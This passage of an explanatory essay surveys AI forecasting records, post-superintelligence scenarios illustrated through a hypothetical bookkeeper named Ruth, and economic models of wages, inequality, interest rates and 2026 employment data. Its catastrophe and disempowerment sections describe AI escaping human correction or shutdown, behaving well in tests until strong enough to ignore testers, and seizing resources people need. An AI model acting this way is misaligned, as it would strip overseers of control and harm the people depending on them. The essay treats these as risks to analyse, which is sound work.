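| Score on cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
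| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most test scores well, though some were helped by a new OpenAI model that raised the mathematics score to 24% while the survey was still open. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and about three times as much public concern as there was. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores no better or worse than those who expected them later. So two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level machines will arrive.

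Trends in measured quantities are the safest things to forecast a year or so ahead. Albright's result suggests that trends in computing can hold for decades, but von Foerster's population curve shows that a trend can fail after holding for centuries. Forecasts that a machine will eventually be able to do something have been right more often than the dates attached to them. Simon and Newell's date for chess was 29 years too early, and the 2024 researchers' date for mathematics was 28 years too late. Adding a fixed number of years to every forecast, as many people learned to do after the failures of the 1960s, would have made the recent forecasts less accurate.

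Social effects are harder to assess because forecasters have fewer figures to work from. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviews correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, but economies usually don't change much within eighteen months. The forecasters who were wrong about public opinion and Chinese policy were nearly right about the technology.

A success rate is a poor measure of foresight unless we also know how likely each forecast was to come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has made 69 forecasts for the year ahead since 2018 and counts 33 as correct. That is about what a perfectly informed forecaster would score if each forecast had a 50% chance of coming true, but it is a poor score if they were all easy.

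Nobody has scored a forecast about life after superintelligence, because there has been no such life yet. Every result so far comes from a world in which people made most of the discoveries and human institutions decided how quickly to adopt them. The simple rules did well in the 2022 tournament largely because many things change slowly, and an intelligence explosion might alter that. The record gives some reason to take seriously a claim that machines will one day be able to do a certain job, and to distrust an exact date for it. It gives almost no support to confident statements about how people would live, vote or share the proceeds after superintelligence.

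The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Even if he has, that would settle only a forecast about when such machines arrive.

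## Which outcomes should a model include?

Nobody can forecast life after superintelligence with much confidence, so a planner needs several scenarios, each an internally consistent account of how things could go. Vinge sorted them into three groups in his message of 16 September 1998: no Singularity (or none that anyone can recognize), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff.

Vinge also ranked some possibilities by likelihood, though he called betting on them "really foolish". He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff that starts among huge numbers of small linked computers. The second was that no Singularity happens, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. He ranked intelligence amplification, the route he had favoured in 1993, below both.

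AI researchers tend to expect a slower change. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in every profession within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. This implies about a 50% chance that the transition would take between two and thirty years, and a 40% chance that it would take longer or never happen.

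A planner can learn from Vinge's groups how much time there might be to adapt, but very little about what to adapt to, because a soft takeoff could end with everybody rich or everybody dead.

### Porter's matrix

Mitchell Porter, another member of Hanson's panel, suggested a more systematic method, which starts by collecting all the scenarios, including those without a Singularity, and looking for the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption becomes a question, and each question becomes one axis of a table. Each cell is then a combination of answers, and an empty cell is a kind of scenario that nobody has worked out. Vinge liked the idea but noted that scenario planners sometimes do better with three or four scenarios and a few wild cards.

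Ten yes-or-no questions give the table 1,024 cells, and ten questions with three possible answers give it 59,049, so a person making plans should keep only the questions that people disagree about and whose answers would change that person's life. The number of cells that contain an outcome doesn't show how probable that outcome is.

A small matrix can be useful with just two questions, whether humans keep control and whether ownership is broad. Humans keep control if they can still correct or switch off the most powerful systems, through governments or by other means. Ownership is broad if most people have a secure claim on the income that machines produce, whether through shares, a public fund or a legal right to regular payments.

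| | Broad ownership | Narrow ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | Shared wealth | Ruling owners |
| Humans lose control | Comfortable dependence | Dispossession |

Ruth is a hypothetical 45-year-old bookkeeper who rents a flat, has a small pension and looks after her father. In all four cells, software can do her job better and more cheaply than she can.

Under shared wealth, a public fund owns part of the machine companies and pays her an income. She can vote for a government that promises to change the payments, and that government can make the companies obey. Her father gets better medical care. Her main difficulty may be finding something to do that matters to her.

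In the "ruling owners" outcome, a small group controls the machines and most of the income, and the government answers mainly to them. Ruth may still live better than she does now, because a tiny share of a much larger economy could be a lot of money. But if the payments stop, she can't strike, and her vote may not count for much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

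On an ordinary day, comfortable dependence might feel much like shared wealth. The payments arrive and the medicine works. Ruth still votes, but the politicians follow machine advice that they can't check, and nobody could overrule the machines if they changed course. Her legal claim to an income has value only while the machines respect it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, while entertainment in virtual worlds becomes abundant. Under this kind of dispossession, Ruth could have a thousand brilliant films to watch but be unable to pay for heating.

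Two more scenarios don't fit the matrix. In ordinary continuation, superintelligence doesn't arrive during Ruth's lifetime. Software takes over more of her tasks, she changes jobs once or twice, and she retires on her pension. There may still be recessions, wars and impressive inventions. In a catastrophe, AI kills most or all people, either because humans have lost control of it or because some humans use it as a weapon.

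Ordinary continuation deserves substantial weight, at least for the next fifteen years. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 compared with earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that its importance would be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. They assigned the remaining 30% to smaller effects. But a technology as important as electricity could still end Ruth's career. The experts also gave these answers before METR's report came out.

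### Bostrom's tracks

In 1998 Bostrom proposed a different way to shorten the list of futures. He reasoned that a superintelligence with advanced technology could make the world conform to its values. Its makers would choose those values, and it would have no reason to change the most basic ones later. The world would therefore move towards the state that contained the most of what the superintelligence valued. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once events were on one of the possible courses, they would follow it to the end.

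He expected fairly few tracks, because only values that many influential people held when the first superintelligence appeared would be likely candidates. If he was right, a planner could study the people who will build and control that first superintelligence instead of trying to imagine every possible machine.

The hypothesis holds only if one agent, or several with the same values, dominates. Bostrom suspected that there would be no independent competitors. But if there were two equally powerful systems, one trying to maximize pleasure and the other knowledge, they might divide the matter between them, find structures that provide some of each, or fight and destroy much of it. None of these outcomes is what either system would produce alone, and with ten systems there would be far more possible compromises.

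This track also requires the machine's values to stay the same through many redesigns. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving them, the chance that they survive a hundred redesigns is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the machine checked its successors more carefully and raised the chance for each redesign to 99.99%, the values would have about a 99% chance of surviving all hundred. Even rare errors therefore matter if redesigns are frequent. If the makers told the machine to do whatever people want, the track would have no fixed end, because people change their minds.

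Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values that nobody intended, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one whose only purpose was to make park benches. His doubt is less reassuring now that engineers train AI models, because training can produce a goal that nobody chose.

The track hypothesis is best kept for cases where one system, or one group with a system, gets far ahead of everyone else. A single set of values would then settle both questions in the matrix.

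### One winner or many

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008, discusses whether anyone could get that far ahead. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers in roughly this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

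Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. A leader is more likely to pull away if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky accepted these factors but gave more weight to how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

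Some recent evidence supports each of them. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests a feedback loop that Engelbart never had. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence because it might help other developers, which makes sense only if those developers are close enough behind Anthropic to use it.

If nobody gets far ahead of the others, the future may look more like the one in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. An "em", short for emulation, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Ems live in a few dense, hot cities, and most of them think much faster than people. They work most of the time for wages that barely cover the cost of running them. Many are temporary copies that their owners or employers delete after a short task.

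Biological humans have an easier life. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview with Klein, Hanson expects that they will all have to retire quickly, but that as a group they will be rich and get richer fast. He expects the ems to leave most of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

The word "collectively" matters for Ruth. If one person in ten owns all human wealth, a hundredfold increase in it does nothing for the other nine unless somebody shares it. *Superintelligence 17*, a guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarizes the same danger: if property rights are strong and machines can replace workers cheaply, all income goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and land. The period meant by "for a while" could also be short. If ems think a thousand times faster than people, they experience a century in about five weeks.

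The part of Hanson's book about biological humans matters most to a person making plans. A critic on Econlib (2016) complained that this part makes up only about 2% of the book, even though biological humans' prosperity makes the scenario look very bright.

Competition could also produce a disaster that would never appear in economic statistics. According to *Superintelligence 18*, from the same guide, Bostrom suggested that minds without conscious experience might eventually be the most efficient workers. If they replaced humans, Earth might have a highly advanced civilization "with nobody there to benefit".

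### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control without any machine rebelling. They think economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they tend to break down if they treat people too badly. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers.

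Suppose machines take over that work gradually, through steps that may each look sensible to the person taking them. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to faster competitors. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. The companies use their growing income to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

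Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first is close to comfortable dependence, and the second to dispossession. The researchers compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can use modern tools to make and share more elaborate traditional work than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the surrounding states.

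Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies politicians are afraid to offend them. But they live among workers who expect to retire, and the officials and police who carry out the laws are human. Their influence shows that a group can keep power without working, but not that everybody could do so at once.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, organize and resist, so he thinks a believable scenario should include serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that losses in one area weaken people's defences in the others. Timing also matters, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. People would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when the harm is hardest to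 see.

Jedlička also proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause by expecting superhuman machines. In the same way, customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms may stop investing in human skills before machines can replace them. Ruth's employer might stop training bookkeepers because it expects a machine that never arrives, so this kind of disruption also belongs in ordinary continuation.

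### How likely is a catastrophe?

The case for expecting a catastrophe is that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any person, and nobody knows how to guarantee the goals of such a system. Good behaviour in tests can't prove that it will behave well once it is strong enough to ignore the testers. Many goals, not just malicious ones, would give it a reason to take energy and other resources that people need. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, but people who permanently lost control of a superintelligence couldn't correct the design and try again.

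Competition makes this worse, since one developer's caution helps little if a rival is careless. In 1998 Vinge described two countries in an arms race, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good, and both taking enormous risks in the last hours. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

Doubters dispute several steps of this argument. Even if power is useful to a machine, it may not seek unlimited amounts of it. Developers may find and correct dangerous behaviour while their systems are still weak, and rival systems may restrain one another. Killing every human is also far harder than defeating an army, because people live almost everywhere, and early machines would need some of them to run mines, factories and power stations. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50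 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Some panelists expected such events to lead to protective laws before anything much worse happened.

The two sides disagree mostly about how much warning people would get. A soft takeoff leaves time for small failures to happen and for people to fix them, while a hard one might leave almost none. The doubters' arguments are stronger against extinction than against a permanent loss of control, since a system could control the world without killing everyone in it.

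Surveys give some idea of how experts weigh these arguments:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 5% |
| The same researchers | "Extremely good" outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, on the same assumption | 10% |
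| 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, at some time before 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| The same experts | The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

The researchers surveyed in 2023 had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Individual answers varied widely around the medians. While 38% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, 42% gave it less than 5%. Most of them (64%) gave some chance to both extremes.

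Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls reports that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Headlines left out most of the context for that figure. It was the median answer from a very divided group, it assumed that the machines exist, and it covered a category that could include disasters other than extinction.

Wording can change the answers too. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, it gave a 50% chance by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the researchers ask about several topics in more than one way to detect these effects. The researchers also compared people who replied with those who didn't, using the demographic details available, but age or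 nationality can't show whether worried researchers were more willing to reply.

Readers can also mistake a forecast of how many panelists will choose an outcome for the probability of that outcome. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a result that the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as a probability and then corrected. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving the scenario a 23% chance. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

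These figures are considered opinions, not measurements. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, which covered many questions. The figures justify including both a catastrophe and a very good outcome in any set of scenarios, but they can't show that one is twice as likely as the other.

### What the scenarios share

Experts expect some outcomes to change whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* puts US life expectancy in 2100 at 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, up from 79. The forecasts show life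 satisfaction worldwide barely changing in either case.

The "rapid" forecasts assume that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, yet the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by a surprisingly modest 5% a year in 2050. The experts may believe that institutions will slow growth, or they may not have fully worked out what the assumption implies. They did give a one-in-ten chance to growth of at least 10%.

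For Ruth, the six scenarios overlap as follows:

| Feature of her life | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| She needs food, housing and energy | Every scenario she survives |
| Machines do more of the work that people now do for pay | Every scenario she survives |
| Information and entertainment are cheap | Every scenario she survives |
| Criminals use AI to deceive her | Probably every scenario, at least in the early years |
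| Medicine gives her a longer life | Ordinary continuation, shared wealth and comfortable dependence; under ruling owners, if they pay for it |
| Most of her income comes from something other than work | Shared wealth and comfortable dependence; under ruling owners, if they allow it |
| Her vote can help change who gets the income | Ordinary continuation and shared wealth |
| She can live on her wages until she retires | Ordinary continuation only |
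| Machines outbid her for necessities | Dispossession only |

A feature shared by all of a planner's scenarios may still be wrong, because the same person wrote them all. All these versions of Ruth's life, for example, assume that she remains a biological human, although Vinge thought that people might become superhuman themselves. He suggested including a few wild cards, which is a sensible precaution, and a good one would be that Ruth is offered the chance to become superhuman.

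## What do economic models say about wages, wealth and scarcity?

Ruth's scenarios differ mainly in what her work is worth and who owns the machines. Economists have analysed these two questions in more detail than any other part of life after superintelligence. They usually write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do, so the machines in their models replace people but need not be much smarter than them.

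The models' forecasts depend on assumptions about how machines, workers and owners will behave, and the mathematics can't show that those assumptions are correct.

### The price of a replacement

Suppose Ruth earns $25 an hour as a bookkeeper, and then a machine can do an hour of her work equally well for $5. An employer who only wants the books done will now pay her at most $5 an hour. Her wage doesn't have to fall to zero, because hiring her still saves $5 of machine time. But if the machine's cost halves every two years, her wage can be at most 16 cents an hour after ten years.

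Under this mechanism, the wage can fall below the cost of living. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if a machine did his work better, faster and "for less than it costs me to eat".

The limit on Ruth's wage can also rise, because the cost of using a machine includes what it could have earned elsewhere. If the same computer chips could earn $40 an hour designing medicines, their owner will want at least that much to use them for bookkeeping, and Ruth can keep her $25 an hour. Even a low wage may buy a lot if machines make goods cheaper. If everything she buys falls to a tenth of its present price, $5 will buy what $50 buys now.

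The result is very different if machines can't do some necessary task. Suppose treating a patient takes nine hours of paperwork and one hour of nursing, so 100 hours of human work treat ten patients. If plentiful machines take over the paperwork, people can spend all 100 hours nursing and treat 100 patients. More machines won't raise that number, because there are no more hours of nursing. Since nurses are now the only thing in short supply, their pay could rise as much as tenfold.

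This requires at least 900 hours of machine time. With only 180 hours, the hospital can treat 28 patients. People spend 28 hours nursing and the other 72 doing paperwork alongside the machines. As long as some people still do paperwork and anyone can switch between the two jobs, an hour of human work earns no more than an hour of machine time. Workers gain only when there are enough machines to free them for work that machines can't do. If machines can later do the nursing too, pay falls to the cost of a machine nurse.

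### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing each one needs, starting with the least. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. It also encourages people to build more machines, which makes those remaining tasks more valuable and so raises wages. Wages rise or fall depending on which process is faster.

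Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines take over | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Grows much faster | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Grows about ten times as fast as in business as usual | Collapse sooner |
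| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, while some stay difficult for a long time | Keeps growing | Collapse, then recover and rise with output |

Korinek and Suh took the periods of 20 and five years from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. Their main result is that wages can collapse even if machines never learn to do everything. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that this happens if automation moves too quickly for investment to keep up. A recovery that took 20 years would come too late for Ruth, who is 45.

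Whether wages can rise forever depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks are. Korinek and Suh suggest there is reason to expect a limit because the human brain has finite computing capacity. That is a good argument that full automation is possible, but it doesn't show when full automation will happen or whether it will be cheap. People may also choose to keep some jobs human, such as those of priests and judges, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also benefit workers, though society would give up a growing share of the output it could have had.

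The typical household in this model owns the machines as well as its labour, so it can get richer while wages collapse. Ruth has only a small pension, so her income would collapse if wages did.

### "We won't be missed"

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages. He assumes that machines can eventually do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

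Restrepo proves that, in his model, machines eventually do all types of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people did one type, their fixed number would hold back the growing economy, and their pay would rise until it was worth replacing them. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost, so pay is limited even in jobs that machines never take.

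Labour's share of total income then falls towards zero, even if nobody's pay is cut. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 today and keep earning $60, while the $40 that goes to owners grows by 30% a year. After ten years, the owners receive about $551 and labour's share is about 10%. After twenty years, it is below 1%.

Restrepo estimates how small people's contribution could become by comparing the computing power of brains and machines. At the low end of the estimates he cites, a brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25. All the world's computers can perform about 10^21, so people still have roughly 80,000 times as much computing power. He cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54, at which point people's contribution would be negligible. He concludes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse,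 but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

He also proves that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AGI, work as before and earn their old wages.

The proof is valid, but it gives Ruth little reassurance. It concerns total wages, so a few people's gains could hide losses for many others. It also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. Real workers also need land, energy and equipment, and the people in the zone would have to bid for these against a much richer machine economy. Restrepo acknowledges this problem, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy too. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model depend on machinery that becomes more useful elsewhere, which largely explains why their wages can collapse while total wages in Restrepo's model cannot.

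In Restrepo's model, the economy grows as fast as computing power, or faster if machines also do science. Growth never becomes explosive, partly because he assumes that computing power grows at a steady rate.

How this world arrives matters more to Ruth than its final state. If computing power is the main shortage, machines take over her tasks gradually, as they become cheap enough, and she has time to move to other tasks. If the main obstacle is finding the right method, her wage may hold up for years and then drop suddenly when somebody finds it.

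### Who would own the machines?

If nearly all income goes to owners of capital, a person's share of income depends almost entirely on how much capital they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think his argument is wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

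In the past, when the rich accumulated more equipment, each new piece earned less, because a worker can use only so many hammers. Workers became more valuable because they had more equipment to use. If robots can use the hammers, extra equipment stays valuable and workers no longer gain from it.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half own 1%. If all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for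 any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Different saving habits would widen the gap further. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 30% a year on their wealth. One spends half of its income and the other reinvests everything. After twenty years, the first has about $16 million and the second about $190 million, while a family that started with nothing and can't earn a wage still has nothing.

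The same would be true of countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up because they had many workers who became far more productive with imported equipment. If machines don't need workers, they would lose that advantage. Natural resources would not replace it soon, because only about 5% of the world's income goes to their owners.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners can't escape it. Higher returns let investors shift their wealth between countries faster. At a return of 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about ten years to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At 100%, it takes a year at most.

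Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that labour's share of income may fall a long way but doubts it will reach zero. A fall to zero would require either machines that can replace people perfectly at everything or a stock of machines that grows forever. People will keep building machines only while the return covers the reward they want for waiting and the value the machines lose each year.

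Fast progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with 5–10% for equipment in the past. To earn 5% on a $100 machine, an investor needs it to bring in at least $12 in the first year if it loses $7 of its value, and at least $35 if it loses $30. Albrecht thinks the stock of machines could stop growing while labour still receives, say, 30% of income. Until then, a tax on capital would also hurt workers, because there would be fewer machines to make their work more productive.

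He is right that labour's share can fall without reaching zero. But his claim that perfect replacement would make labour worthless goes further than Restrepo's model, in which replaceable workers still earn what a machine would cost. The exact endpoint also matters less for planning than for theory. If labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, most people without savings will need help from somebody who has them, unless total output has grown enough to make up for the fall.

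Mowshowitz asks why inequality would matter in such a rich world. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. A very small tax could support everyone in comfort, if somebody could enforce it. This is a good reply to the claim that people would necessarily be poor, but there is still a danger, as he accepts, that extreme wealth would turn into political power. Inequality would also matter for anything people have to outbid one another to get.

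### What would stay scarce?

A positional good is valuable because others don't have it, such as first place in a race or a particular site. Suppose 10,000 families want one of the 1,000 houses on a beautiful bay. If everyone's income rises tenfold, there are still only 1,000 houses, and their price will probably rise about tenfold. If only the richest families' incomes rise, everyone else has less chance of living there. Machines could build an identical bay elsewhere, which would satisfy people who like the view but not those who want the famous address.

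Land is only partly positional. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but not the prices of ordinary houses around Kansas City. Most of the value of those houses comes from the building, which robots could replace cheaply, or from being near other people. The price of a typical American house, about $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. So land in general is not yet very scarce, though it could become so if people covered much of it with solar panels and robot factories. Trammell and Patel think that nearly all income would then go to the owners of natural resources, instead of 5%. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of resources such as minerals can eventually stop growth while wages collapse.

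The supply of energy is less fixed, since people can build more power stations, but demand from machines could still price households out if it grows faster than supply.

Rising prices for necessities could cancel out the savings from cheaper goods. Suppose Ruth spends 40% of her income on rent and energy and the rest on things that machines can make. If the machine-made things become 90% cheaper and her rent and energy bills double, the same purchases will cost 86% of her current income. If the bills triple instead, the total will be 126%.

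Human attention would also stay scarce. Machines might write a million good songs a day, but people would have no more hours for listening, so a songwriter would find it even harder to get an audience. Time with a particular person would be limited too. If Ruth's father wants to spend the afternoon with his daughter, a more skilful companion would not be a substitute. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when they could have a tireless machine with the skills of the world's best. Somebody who wants to get over a phobia probably wouldn't. But replacing people this way might use too much computing power to be worthwhile, so he thinks people may keep sociable work such as hospitality and live performance.

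### What can interest rates show?

Investors' behaviour may show what they expect, because they have money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting either abundance or extinction should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has even less, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

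A common rule in economics makes this more exact. Leaving out uncertainty, the real interest rate is roughly

impatience + *θ* × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction,

where *θ* (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, *θ* equal to 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 20%, it is 21%. If they expect growth of 2% and a 10% risk of extinction each year, it is 13%.

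As evidence, Chow and colleagues show that countries with faster growth, or higher expectations of it, have tended to have higher real interest rates. Earlier researchers had found a weak or even negative relationship, but they mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation. In the forum post that became their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or the markets were badly wrong.

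AI could also make the economy grow quickly without raising interest rates. A guest argument in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) is that economic growth can take different forms. For example, it may bring new products, and a person who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a strong reason to save for it. Uncertainty can also make people save more.

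In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). AI makes the owners of risky assets such as shares much richer. Other households expect to have less to spend later, so they want to save, which pushes down the return on safe bonds. If Maresca is right, Ruth can't tell from low rates whether to expect ordinary continuation or a boom whose profits go to a few owners, although her life would be very different in the two cases.

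Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest after releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. On the simple theory, this would mean that investors responded to good news about AI by expecting slower growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited plenty. That is possible but odd, and Maresca's explanation fits the direction of the change better. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that rates fell after companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose after releases of models that anyone could download.

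Real interest rates have risen since 2020, but probably not because of AI. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Professional forecasters' estimates of it for the United States fell by about two percentage points before the pandemic and have since risen by about one. The main estimates were never much above 3% between 2007 and 2025.

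Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the natural rate over three-day periods around AI news and found a total fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the natural rate's overall rise, and news from the central bank for none of it. These results don't support the idea that investors have begun to expect an AI boom, though the method could miss beliefs that change slowly between announcements. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, the financial writer Matthew Klein (2026) thinks real rates in August were still too low for even a long productivity boom like that of the 1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year.

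Bond investors as a group don't seem to expect huge and widely shared growth soon. This is some evidence against such growth, but well-informed people can be wrong together, as the forecasters surprised by recent AI progress were.

### Jobs in 2026

The best data on jobs come from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used its records for 3.5 to 5 million workers, and an August 2026 update extended the study to that June. The study found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. Employment at the firms it followed had risen by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

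Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (89% of its old level instead of 110%). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no similar gap.

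The employment gap for young workers has grown mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them, not because firms are dismissing more. It appears mostly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI is better at knowledge people can write down and teach than at knowledge that comes with experience. Base pay has hardly changed so far.

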